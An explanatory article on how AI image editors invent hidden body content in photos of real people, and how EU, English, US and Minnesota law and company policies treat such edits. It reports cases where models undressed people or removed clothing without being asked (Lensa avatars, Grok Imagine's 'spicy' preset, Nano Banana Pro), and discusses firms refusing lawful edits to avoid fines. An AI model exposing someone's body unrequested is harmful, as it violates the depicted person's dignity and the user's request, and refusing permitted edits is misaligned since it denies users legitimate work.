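# Edits to photos of real people: when an image model fabricates a body

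## How image models edit a photograph and why they must invent what it does not show

An AI image editor takes a photograph and a request, usually a sentence in ordinary language, and returns a new picture. People use them to swap a background, restore an old print, try on a coat or turn a selfie into a cartoon. The photo often shows an identifiable person, meaning a real person whom a viewer could recognise from the face, body, name or context of the image. Clothing, furniture, the pose and the edge of the frame always leave some of the body occluded. When an edit calls for an occluded part, the model has nothing to copy, so it generates skin, anatomy or a body shape, referred to here as fabricated body content.

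Nearly all of this invention is harmless, as when a model adds shoulders to a colleague's headshot. The same process can also turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or nearly nude one, which is called nudification. If the person did not agree to it, the result is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), even though no camera recorded it. A rule against all invention would therefore forbid both kinds of edit.

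### How an edit is made

One example is FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model whose design Black Forest Labs has published (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025). An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and unpacks them again, turns the uploaded photo into a sequence of tokens, which are small bundles of numbers that each cover a patch of the image. The system places these next to tokens for the written request and tokens for the new picture. The new picture's tokens start as random noise. A large network processes the whole sequence and computes a correction to the noisy tokens, the system applies it, and the cycle repeats until the noise has become a clean image in compressed form. The autoencoder then unpacks this image into pixels. The process takes three to five seconds for a picture of about a million pixels.

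The network learns its corrections from spoiled pictures. During training the developers take a finished picture $x$ and some random noise $\varepsilon$ and mix them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean picture and at $t=1$ it is all noise. The network receives the mixture, the original photo $y$ and the instruction $c$, and predicts $\varepsilon - x$, the direction from picture to noise. To generate an image, the model starts with noise and moves in the opposite direction. After training on millions of linked pictures and instructions, the network approximates $p(x \mid y, c)$, the probability distribution of pictures that would plausibly follow from this photo and this instruction. An edit is one sample from that distribution, and the starting noise determines which one.

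### Marked regions and whole pictures

The older way to edit with a generative model is inpainting, in which the user marks a region and the model regenerates only that region. Any fabricated content is therefore inside the marked region, and anybody checking the result knows where to look.

In instruction-based editing, the user doesn't mark a region to change. They write "make the dress green" and the model generates a whole new picture, including the face. The model is conditioned on the original pixels but doesn't copy them. Faces match the original when they do because training rewarded matches, and sometimes they don't match. Batifol and colleagues show this with their own model. When asked to put a woman in a green dress, change the painting behind her and rewrite the text on a television, the model keeps her recognisable. When the same request also includes a red tablecloth and slightly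 warmer light, she looks like someone else. In another failure they show, the model was told to move a coffee to the left and added milk foam.

Other editors also make unrequested changes. Captain (2025), who reviews consumer technology, asked ChatGPT to colourise a black-and-white photo. It coloured the photo well but also changed the composition and the person's facial expression.

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the drift on a larger scale. They ran 84 portraits through three open-weight editors (models whose parameters anyone can download and run), with 20 requests each, such as showing the person as a doctor or as a wheelchair user. None of the requests mentioned skin tone, but 62 to 71 per cent of the 5,040 results, depending on the editor, had lighter skin than the source. The figure was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black sitters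 and 44 per cent for White sitters. These percentages come from two AI models and probably overstate what a casual viewer would notice. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin, human raters gave a sample of the edits an average of about 3.2, while the AI models gave the same images about 3.5 to 3.6. The human ratings still showed lightening and confirmed the gap between racial groups.

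All of this concerns parts of the person that the photo did show.

### A guess about the hidden part

For the parts it did not show, the useful form of the distribution is

$$p(\text{hidden content} \mid \text{visible content},\ \text{request})$$

The model works from what is to the right of the bar, which does not include the person's actual body. Two people who would look identical in the photo but have completely different bodies under their coats give the model the same input, so it draws their bodies from the same distribution. A viewer can learn nothing about the real body from the output beyond what the photo already revealed.

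Visible details such as a full face, a thin wrist or the way a shirt hangs can narrow the range of likely builds. The model may also draw on other pictures of the same person, either because it trained on many photos of a celebrity or because the user uploaded several. Even with this information, the body it generates is still a guess.

Researchers who try to reproduce the body accurately run into this limit. *Pro-Pose* (Mishra, Jafarian and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a system that turns a casual snapshot into a full-length portrait in a new pose and plain clothing, partly so that shoppers can try on garments virtually. The researchers concede that hidden regions of the body "cannot be faithfully reconstructed from a single view". Given only a photo from behind, their model makes up the face. In one failure case, it made the thighs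 visibly thinner than the real person's. When the system's estimate of someone's build looks unreliable, one of their remedies is to substitute the measurements of a different person with a similar build, which makes the picture look less distorted but gives the subject someone else's proportions.

A face only loosely constrains the body an image model generates for it, as a dataset in *Odo* (Khandelwal, Kamath and Jain, 2025) shows. To train a body-reshaping tool, Khandelwal and colleagues took 1,523 faces, some synthetic and some from free stock-photo sites, and generated 15 full-length pictures from each, every one from fresh noise: five thin, five fat and five muscular. The prompt named the build, and the clothing and scene varied between sets, so the 15 pictures were not repeats of a single request. Still, the same face could be given all three builds. Even when only the word for the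 build changed, the background and the apparent size of the person shifted between pictures, which Khandelwal and colleagues attributed partly to the new noise. Of 45,690 possible before-and-after pairs, they kept 18,573, after discarding those with duplicated limbs, warped garments, faces that had drifted or bodies that had barely changed.

### Ordinary edits that need a body

None of the following requests has anything to do with nudity, and each makes the model supply something the photo lacks.

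- A full-length figure from a headshot. Everything below the collar is new. Mishra and colleagues did this in bulk to make training data, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to extend cropped faces into head-to-toe portraits in a black tank top and shorts. The bare arms and legs in those portraits belong to nobody.
- A figurine. Selfies turned into realistic 3D figurines were a craze in 2025. A figurine needs legs, a build and a pose, and a selfie usually has none of them.
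- A change of outfit. A summer dress in place of a winter coat needs arms, a neckline and perhaps knees. An outfit that covers more than the old one still needs a body shape to hang on.
- The removal of an object in front of the person. One of the demonstrations by Batifol and colleagues starts from a woman with something covering part of her face and asks the model to take it away. The skin underneath is a guess. With a towel or a bag held against the torso, the model also has to settle whether there is clothing behind it.
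- A wider frame. A photo that stops at the chest may continue into a shirt, a swimsuit or nothing at all, and the pixels at the edge do not always tell which.

Some of these edits, such as the summer dress, legitimately produce an exposure increase, meaning that the edited photo shows more of the person's body uncovered than the uploaded one did. Users expect the request to determine how much skin is shown, but in several documented cases it has not.

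### Exposure that nobody requested

The first well-known case dates from late 2022, when Magic Avatars, a feature of Prisma Labs' photo-retouching app Lensa, became a craze. According to *Avatars Gone Wild*, users uploaded 10 to 20 photos and chose a gender, and the app produced portraits in various art styles with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. The app's terms prohibited nudes. Melissa Heikkilä tried it for MIT Technology Review (2022) and got 100 avatars, of which 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Her colleagues' avatars showed them as astronauts and warriors. She wrote in her first article for the magazine that her Asian heritage seemed to be the only thing the model had picked up from her selfies. CyberGhost VPN's *Lensa App's Magic Avatars Sparks Controversy Over Sexualized Results* quotes Olivia Snow's account in Wired.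 She uploaded only headshots and still received several fully nude pictures, in which the model had fabricated everything below the neck.

Heikkilä's count is also the closest thing here to a simple repeated test, with one person using one app to make a hundred avatars, some clothed and some not. A short test of such a product can miss the problem. At a rate of 16 topless avatars in 100, a tester who made only five would have had roughly a 42 per cent chance of seeing none (0.84^5).

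Grok Imagine, the image and video generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a less clear case. In August 2025, Jess Weatherbed asked it for pictures of Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival, as she reported in The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She chose one of Swift in a skirt and halter top to turn into a video, and picked "spicy" from four presets. The clip showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong. Weatherbed told BBC News, "I in no way asked it to remove her clothing" (*Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*). Her typed prompt didn't ask for that, but choosing a preset called "spicy" in a tool built to offer suggestive video is a request of some kind. It seems fairer to say that she asked for something suggestive and got nudity. The starting picture was AI-generated,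 so this was not an edit of an uploaded photo, although the person in it is real.

With some of the other stills, the same preset produced only swaying or a suggestive gesture. BBC News could not verify the videos independently, though it noted that Gizmodo had reported similar ones of other famous women. When Weatherbed asked the still-image generator for nudity outright, it returned blank squares. The video step also had limits, since the service blocked some of the clips that Gizmodo tried and, in Weatherbed's tests, gave pictures of children only generic movement, but it still undressed Swift. In January 2026, five months after her test, users of Grok were undressing people in photographs on a mass scale.

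The third case involved no preset. In November 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image editor aimed at professionals and one of the most capable then on sale. Robert Hart, who wrote The Verge's *Google's new AI image creator took my shirt off*, wanted a greetings card, and the model removed his shirt. "I didn't ask it to," he wrote. Most people would not call a picture of a shirtless man an intimate image, but the model still exposed more of his body than the request called for. This is one reporter's account of one session, so it doesn't show how often this happened to other people.

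### Where the skin comes from

The usual explanation for why image models sometimes undress women is their training data. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a vast set of images scraped from the internet, which has many pictures of naked or barely dressed women. Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in AI systems at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that such data associates women with sexual content and men with professional content. If a request doesn't specify clothing, the model produces clothed and undressed figures in roughly the proportions found in training pictures of similar subjects and styles, so a portrait of a woman in a fantasy style will sometimes come out undressed.

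Nobody traced Heikkilä's 16 topless avatars back to particular training pictures, so the link between them and the known contents of the dataset is an inference. When she told the app that she was male, the avatars wore clothes and she could recognise herself in them. This fits the data explanation, but she suspected that the app used different prompts for men. If so, some of the difference came from instructions that Prisma Labs had written. Ryan Steed, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the general point to her that people choose the data and decide whether to correct for it. Prisma Labs responded that "sporadic sexualization" happened to all genders.

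The skin-tone work gives better support for the mechanism. Seo and colleagues took the editor with the most drift and began each request with a description of the sitter's visible features, including skin tone. On a five-point scale of how far the person's apparent race had changed, scores fell by 1.48 points for Black sitters and 1.23 for Indian sitters, and hardly moved for White sitters. The model's parameters stayed the same and only the text it was conditioned on changed, yet the drift shrank most for the groups where it had been largest. By the same logic, describing the clothing in the request should leave less for the model to fill in, though Seo and colleagues did not test this.

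Applying the training-data explanation to Grok Imagine or Nano Banana Pro is a further guess, because they are different models that were trained differently. For Grok, xAI's own decisions are another possible explanation. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped draft British legislation on sexual deepfakes, saw bias in the technology but mainly blamed those decisions, saying, "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design". A preset designed to make suggestive clips can produce nudity even if the training data isn't skewed.

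### Why a false body can still injure

An edited picture can wrong the person shown even though the body in it is a guess. Someone who recognises the face usually cannot tell a plausible body from the true one, because they have only the visible part of the person to go on, as the model did. A good edit is also, by design, one that looks right. The person shown could prove the body false only by disclosing what she had kept covered.

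The injury also does not depend on anyone being fooled. Heikkilä knew that her avatars were inventions, they were stylised rather than photographic, and she saw them before any reader did. She still called the experience "crushingly disappointing". The fakes of Swift were public. In January 2024, before Grok Imagine existed, sexual deepfakes with her face drew millions of views on X and Telegram. Baroness Owen, who proposed the British amendment that McGlynn helped draft, told BBC News that every woman, celebrity or not, should be able to choose who owns intimate images of her. That right does not depend on whether the anatomy is accurate. RAINN, the largest American organisation against sexual violence, takes the same view in *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* and classes the making of such images as sexual abuse by means of technology. These statements come from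 campaigners and from people who saw altered images of themselves. They make a good case that the harm is real, but they cannot establish how common it is or how long it lasts.

An edit that falsifies a person's body can hurt them even when it contains no nudity. Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes the skin grow too fast and blister. In 2026 she found a photo of herself in a newsletter at work with the redness gone and the hard skin on her hands smoothed away. No one had asked her whether she wanted this. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) takes its title from her reaction. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures. The design company Canva said that its software does not retouch photos automatically and that it was looking into the case, so the cause is not yet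 known. Morgan said that the edit had wiped out, in seconds, years of hospital appointments and bullying.

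## What the law counts as an intimate image of a real person

The European Union, England and Wales, and the United States all judge an edited image by what it appears to show. Proving that the real body looks different therefore does not help a person accused of making a fake nude. The laws differ on which parts of the body count, how lifelike the picture must be, and whether the offender is the company that supplies the tool, the person who uses it or the person who posts the result.

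### The European Union's definition

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A new Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation itself, so agreeing to pose nude for a photographer does not count as consent to a synthetic nude.

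Recital 12 explains "intimate parts" and "realistic", which the new article doesn't define. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 12 lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and "exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae". The word "notably" introduces the list, so it may not be complete, but thighs, stomachs and shoulders are not on it. The ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. It therefore covers a picture of someone in a thong that bares the buttocks, but not one of someone in an ordinary bikini.

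A picture is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner". A convincing nude of a politician would count even if the setting were absurd, such as the moon, or the model had made up the anatomy. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies do not count, and neither do non-realistic artistic nudes. Many AI portrait styles put a recognisable face on a body with lifelike proportions and then add brushstrokes. The recital does not settle whether such a picture is a credible depiction or a piece of art.

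Under Article 5(1b), an edit to an existing picture falls outside the ban if it neither increases the exposure of any intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity. Replacing the background of an existing nude, brightening it or adding a heading meets this test, but removing a towel to expose intimate parts does not. Because only intimate parts count, replacing a winter coat with a summer dress that bares the arms and knees also falls outside the ban. So do some edits that the person shown might well hate. Reshaping the breasts of someone who is already nude in the source photo exposes nothing new, so on the wording it isn't banned, though recital 16 preserves any protection national law gives to people's image, privacy and dignity.

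The virtual try-on and medical applications mentioned in Recital 12 are outside the ban only when no intimate parts are visible or the person depicted has explicitly agreed. A virtual try-on app that edits a stranger's photo to show them in a see-through bra is therefore not exempt. As an exception to the consent rule, doctors may generate intimate images for diagnosis and treatment when the patient is incapable of consenting, for instance in an emergency.

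### When a provider breaks the EU ban

Under Recital 12, the EU allows developers to build models that can draw naked people. The ban applies when a provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into service, releases it in one of two situations.

The ban covers two cases. The first is a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited images, such as an app sold for undressing people. The second is a general-purpose editor, whose provider breaks the ban if the system's design, training or features make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

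The recital gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Whether a measure is reasonable depends on the system. It is adequate if it matches the current state of the art and demonstrably prevents the images or sufficiently reduces their likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways around it. The provider's duty continues after release, when it must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

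The EU set no numerical threshold for these safeguards, and the article and the recital don't quite match. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A service that handles a million edits a day with a failure rate of one in 100,000 would still produce ten banned images daily. That service might violate the article, read strictly, even if it meets the recital's standard.

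"Reproducible" has no definition either. Lensa's Magic Avatars produced topless portraits too often for them to be dismissed as chance, though whether stylised avatars are realistic enough to count is a separate question. Grok Imagine's "spicy" preset is also relevant because "user-facing functionalities" are among the factors in the article. By contrast, the image editor that removed a male reporter's shirt produced nothing on the EU's list.

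Deployers, the AI Act's word for those who use a system, break the ban only if they use it in order to make the prohibited material. The writer who uploaded headshots to Lensa and received unintended nudes would not have broken the ban, though the company might have.

Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for the Swedish digital-rights site Femte juli, that a person who makes a fake nude on a home computer also breaches the AI Act. This is doubtful, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Alexandersson adds that national criminal law would usually deal with such people anyway, in Sweden through offences such as unlawful breach of privacy or defamation.

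The EU ban on AI nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, enforce it, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, published that day. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The ceiling is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudification start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000.

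The Commission also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, and the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027. The final version would be a good place to clarify what "realistic" and "reproducible" mean in practice, although the guidelines do not bind the courts.

### England and Wales: the intimate state

English law treats more images as intimate but has a narrower test for realism. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, headed *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*, added two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A "purported intimate image" is one that appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of an adult in an "intimate state".

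The meaning of "intimate state" comes from section 66D of the 2003 Act, which Parliament wrote to cover the sharing of intimate images. A person is in an intimate state when doing something a reasonable person would consider sexual, when using the toilet, or when all or part of the genitals, buttocks or breasts is exposed. Exposed parts include those visible through wet or otherwise transparent clothing and those covered only by underwear. They also include parts hidden by something other than clothing, such as a hand or a black bar, if the hidden area is no bigger than underwear would typically cover, so putting stars over the nipples of a fake nude does not make it lawful.

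An intimate state does not include anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding, so a kiss or a shirtless man does not count. The Court of Appeal had already held in *R v Bassett* (2008) that "breasts" in the 2003 Act's voyeurism provisions meant female breasts.

A person commits the creating offence if they intentionally make such an image of someone else who does not consent, and they do not reasonably believe that the other person consents. The prosecution doesn't have to prove a sexual motive, a wish to cause distress, or that the maker showed the image to anyone. General consent is enough in England, whereas EU law requires specific consent. A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse is not guilty. As enacted, the maximum penalty was six months in prison, a fine or both.

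England has its own version of the exposure test. Modifying a photograph counts as creating an intimate image only if the result shows something intimate, or a person, that was not in the original. The condition about an added person covers face swaps, such as putting a colleague's face on a pornographic still, which adds the colleague but no nudity. The EU's exposure test has no such condition. A European court would probably treat the swap as generating a new image of the colleague, but it would have to interpret the law that way.

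Requesting a purported intimate image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes the image and wherever in the world the recipient is. Accepting an offer or posting an open appeal on a forum can count as a request. The law describes requests to "persons", so someone who types an instruction into an AI editor looks more like the creator of the image than someone requesting it, although it does not mention AI prompts.

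### England and Wales: the generator offence

Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which seems wide enough to include model weights. The maximum sentence is three years, and company officers who consent to or connive at the offence are personally liable.

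The test is whether a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would consider that the developer was making or supplying the product for that use. The developer's own account of the product is not decisive. A developer who fails this test still has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the product to create intimate images without consent.

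This defence resembles the EU's safeguards test but puts the developer in a weaker position. Under the EU regulation, the lack of safeguards is part of what makes a general-purpose editor unlawful, so a regulator would presumably have to prove it. In England the defendant has to prove that it took the steps, and "all reasonable steps" sounds more demanding than "reasonable and adequate" ones. However, the developer of a mainstream photo editor can argue, before relying on the defence, that nobody supplied the editor for use as a nudifier. The Act does not settle how far that argument helps a company that knows people are using its editor to undress others.

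Sites that host other people's software get more protection. A host that did not know it was storing a generator commits no offence if it promptly removes it, or disables access to it, on finding out. In October 2026 the Home Office issued non-statutory guidance for the police on these provisions, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

### The Take It Down Act

The main federal statute in the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, punishes publishing intimate images but not creating them. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images that were made or altered with software and that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic depiction of the person shown.

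The law counts an image as intimate if it shows the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple, sexually explicit conduct, or sexual fluids. It does not list buttocks or underwear. To convict someone of publishing a digital forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person depicted did not consent, that they had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years.

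Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to take down a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, reports that Britain has also adopted a 48-hour limit, while the EU has no fixed deadline. For the maker of an image editor, the American duty matters mainly if the product has a public gallery or is part of a social network, because a fake that never leaves the user's account does not trigger it.

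While the bill was before Congress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objected that the removal system could lead platforms to take down lawful images, because a two-day deadline would push them to delete images before checking them. The objection has some force, because a platform can face a penalty for leaving up an image it should have removed but has immunity if it removes a lawful one in good faith.

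### Minnesota and the inner thigh

Minnesota's House File 1606, as introduced in 2025, defined nudifying as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original did not, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the identifiable individual. The bill targeted whoever controls the website, app or software used for nudifying, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

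The bill defined "intimate part" by reference to the state's criminal code, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The code uses that list to define criminal sexual contact, where the inner thigh clearly belongs because a stranger who puts a hand there is committing an assault. But running shorts and many summer dresses also show the inner thigh, so an edit that replaced a runner's tracksuit with shorts could meet the definition even though most people wouldn't call the result nudity.

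xAI, the company behind Grok Imagine, has challenged the Minnesota law on free-speech grounds. In American constitutional law, such a challenge depends heavily on whether the law restricts speech because of its content. If it does, the state normally has to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it, a test known as strict scrutiny.

Minnesota has a useful precedent in *State v. Casillas* (2020). The state supreme court applied strict scrutiny to a statute against sharing private sexual images without consent and upheld it, because the privacy interest was compelling and the statute was narrow enough. But that statute punished people who shared real images. A ban on tools also affects images that nobody shares, and covering the inner thigh makes the ban harder to call narrow.

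*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is a precedent that points the other way. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography, in a case about images that involved no real child. The court did not rule on pictures altered to show identifiable children, which it said implicate the interests of real people. Nudification always involves a real person, so *Ashcroft* helps a toolmaker less than it may seem.

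Before the law passed, Wayne Unger of Quinnipiac University and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told the Associated Press that the bill was too broad to survive in court. Pfefferkorn thought that limiting it to images of real children might save it from a First Amendment challenge, but she also saw a conflict with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It is disputed whether that shield covers pictures generated by a company's own model. The inclusion of the inner thigh would be the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, because the legislature could replace the borrowed list of body parts with one written for pictures.

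### Six pictures under four laws

The table applies the definitions to six results. Each starts from a photo of a fully clothed, identifiable adult who has not consented to the edit, and none shows a sexual act. "Inside" means only that the picture meets the law's definition of an intimate image. Each law sets further conditions for an offence, such as publication under the American Act. The Minnesota column follows the bill as introduced, regardless of the outcome of the challenge.

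| Result of the edit | EU | England and Wales | Take It Down Act | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirtless man | Outside | Outside | Outside | Unsettled: "breast" is not limited to women |
| Woman in a bikini | Outside, unless it bares the buttocks | Unsettled: probably outside, as ordinarily seen in public | Outside | Inside if the inner thigh shows |
| Woman in underwear | Outside, unless it bares a listed part | Inside | Outside, unless it bares a listed part | Inside if the inner thigh shows |
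| Woman in a wet, transparent shirt, breasts visible | Unsettled: is a breast seen through cloth "exposed"? | Inside | Unsettled: is a nipple seen through cloth "uncovered"? | Unsettled: probably inside, if a breast seen through cloth is "depicted" |
| Cartoon nude | Outside | Outside, but unsettled if the face is photographic | Outside | Outside |
| Painted nude | Unsettled: depends on how lifelike the body is | Outside, unless it passes for a photograph | Outside, unless it passes for a photograph | Unsettled: a lifelike painting might convince a reasonable viewer |

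Bikinis are the hardest case for a product rule, because they were one of the things people asked Grok for in January 2026. In England the outcome depends on whether the garment is swimwear or underwear, even though the two may cover the same skin. Bikinis are common on beaches, so the exclusion for things ordinarily seen in public probably applies. A bikini image can still count as intimate because of the pose, since there is a separate ground for images of someone doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual. The law might also cover a string bikini that could pass for lingerie.

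The laws differ on the wet shirt because English law expressly addresses transparent clothing, while the others each rely on a single adjective. In EU law, the stronger reading is that a clearly visible breast counts as exposed, because recital 12 exempts partly nude pictures only where intimate parts "are not revealed". American prosecutors would have more trouble with "uncovered", since a wet shirt is still a covering and courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly.

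Whether a drawn or painted body is covered depends, in English law, on whether the picture looks like a photograph and, in EU law, on whether the body is credible. A lifelike oil painting can therefore fall under the EU's ban but outside the English definition. If an editor attaches a photographic face to a cartoon body, the image may meet the English definition, which extends to images that "include" an apparent photograph of the person, but the body is too cartoonish for the EU's ban.

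### When the person is a child

The "outside" cells apply only to images of adults. The EU placed CSAM under a separate provision, Article 5(1)(bb), which takes its definition from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The provision has no exception for consent, and the exposure test in Article 5(1b) does not apply. The child does not have to be identifiable or real, and the definition includes a person who only appears to be a child. The definition covers sexually explicit conduct and depictions of the sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. The test for the provider's safeguards is the same as for adults.

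In England, the offences of creating and requesting an intimate image apply only if the image appears to show an adult. An image meets this condition if the predominant impression is of an adult, even if some of the physical characteristics are those of someone under 18. An image that appears to show a child comes under older and harsher laws. The Protection of Children Act 1978 treats a computer-made "pseudo-photograph" like a photograph. The test is whether the image is indecent, which does not require an exposed body part. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 also covers drawings and cartoons if they are pornographic and obscene, so a cartoon style, which takes an adult nude outside the intimate-image law, does not necessarily make an image of a child legal.

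American federal law on child pornography covers pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct, which includes the lascivious exhibition of the genitals or pubic area. The Take It Down Act also has a separate offence for images of minors. Consent is irrelevant to this offence, but prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence rises to three years.

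An editor therefore has to estimate how old the person looks before it applies any rule about clothing. Testing the editor on such requests is also legally risky. In recital 13, the EU lists red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system break its own rules, as legitimate only where national law provides a defence for it. A company that generates illegal images of children to check its filter can't assume that good intentions are a legal defence.

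### Too broad, or too easy to escape

Alexandersson objects to the EU ban partly because a tool can hardly determine whether the person in a photo has consented. This is true of general-purpose editors, and their developers will probably respond by blocking all realistic nudes of identifiable people, including those the person wants. Recital 12 addresses consent mainly for systems built to make intimate images, which must be able to collect and demonstrate it. The objection therefore holds for ordinary editors, though it is less clear that much of value is lost.

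Alexandersson also predicts that companies will censor a little too much to avoid enormous fines. The regulation gives them an incentive to do so, because it penalises them for letting through a banned image but not for refusing a lawful swimsuit image. The EU says in recital 14 that the ban applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people and to edits that increase nudity or explicitness, and that it requires only reasonable measures from general-purpose systems. This answers the objection that the rule itself is too broad, but a company worried about fines could still refuse images that the rule allows.

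Open-weight models are a harder problem, partly because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Alexandersson argues that someone who fine-tunes one to undress people and shares the result becomes the provider of a prohibited system, but that the legal position of whoever published the original weights is less clear. Recital 12 also leaves that position unclear. The corrective measures it requires must be reasonable for the system, taking into account how the developer released it, and it gives open-source releases as an example.

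Other critics think the law covers too little. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of only eight were live on a site. For 22, the search found what the brief calls gateway pages, which place a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. Such a page may contain no intimate image, in which case no definition in the table covers it. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

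*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban took effect, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. One day is too short to judge enforcement. The Commission had begun with the services through which people find these tools, sending requests for information under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta.

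## What the image companies' own rules allow and forbid

A company can refuse an edit that the law permits, such as putting a clothed colleague in an ordinary bikini. The EU's ban doesn't cover that edit, and English law probably doesn't either. OpenAI and Google both prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery, but neither company's written rules mention swimwear, so users can only find out whether the edit is allowed by trying it.

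### Three companies' written rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, set the general rules for ChatGPT. They ban "non-consensual intimate content" and any use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the September 2026 report on the risks and safeguards of its current image model, states that sexual deepfakes of real people violate these policies.

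OpenAI's strictest rule appears in its July policy page, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), which forbids users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this rules out removing a stranger from a holiday photo or restoring a portrait of a dead grandparent. The November policies don't repeat the rule. OpenAI's current help page, *Images in ChatGPT*, says users can upload and edit existing images but doesn't mention the people in them. It is unclear whether the July rule still applies.

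Google's main document is the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024. It bans sexually explicit content and content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery. It allows exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary and scientific work. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describes what the app should not produce, including "sexual body parts in an explicit manner". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), a report on one of the company's image models, lists sexually explicit content among the harms to prevent but has no category for photos of real people.

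Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX models, runs a hosted service and releases open-weight models. It described its safeguards for both in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (24 February 2026).

The table compares these documents and a few older ones that the companies have not clearly replaced. It leaves out xAI, Meta, Midjourney and Adobe, whose rules may also cover edits to photos of real people.

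| Question | OpenAI | Google | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a user upload a photo of a real person? | Yes, though the 2025 guidance requires that person's explicit consent | Yes, if the user is an adult | Yes, with no separate rule stated |
| Is swimwear allowed? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Is a painted or stylised nude allowed? | No separate rule; in March 2025 the company aimed to block all erotic imagery | No separate rule; artistic purpose may justify an exception | Silent |
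| Does the rule depend on consent? | Yes, for intimate content and for misleading use of a likeness | Yes, for intimate imagery and for use of someone's image | Its safeguards target non-consensual imagery, but its testers did not assess consent |
| How does anyone show consent? | Silent for still images | No proof before the edit; the person shown can complain afterwards | Silent |
| Are public figures treated differently? | Adults allowed since March 2025 unless they opt out | No written restriction | Silent |
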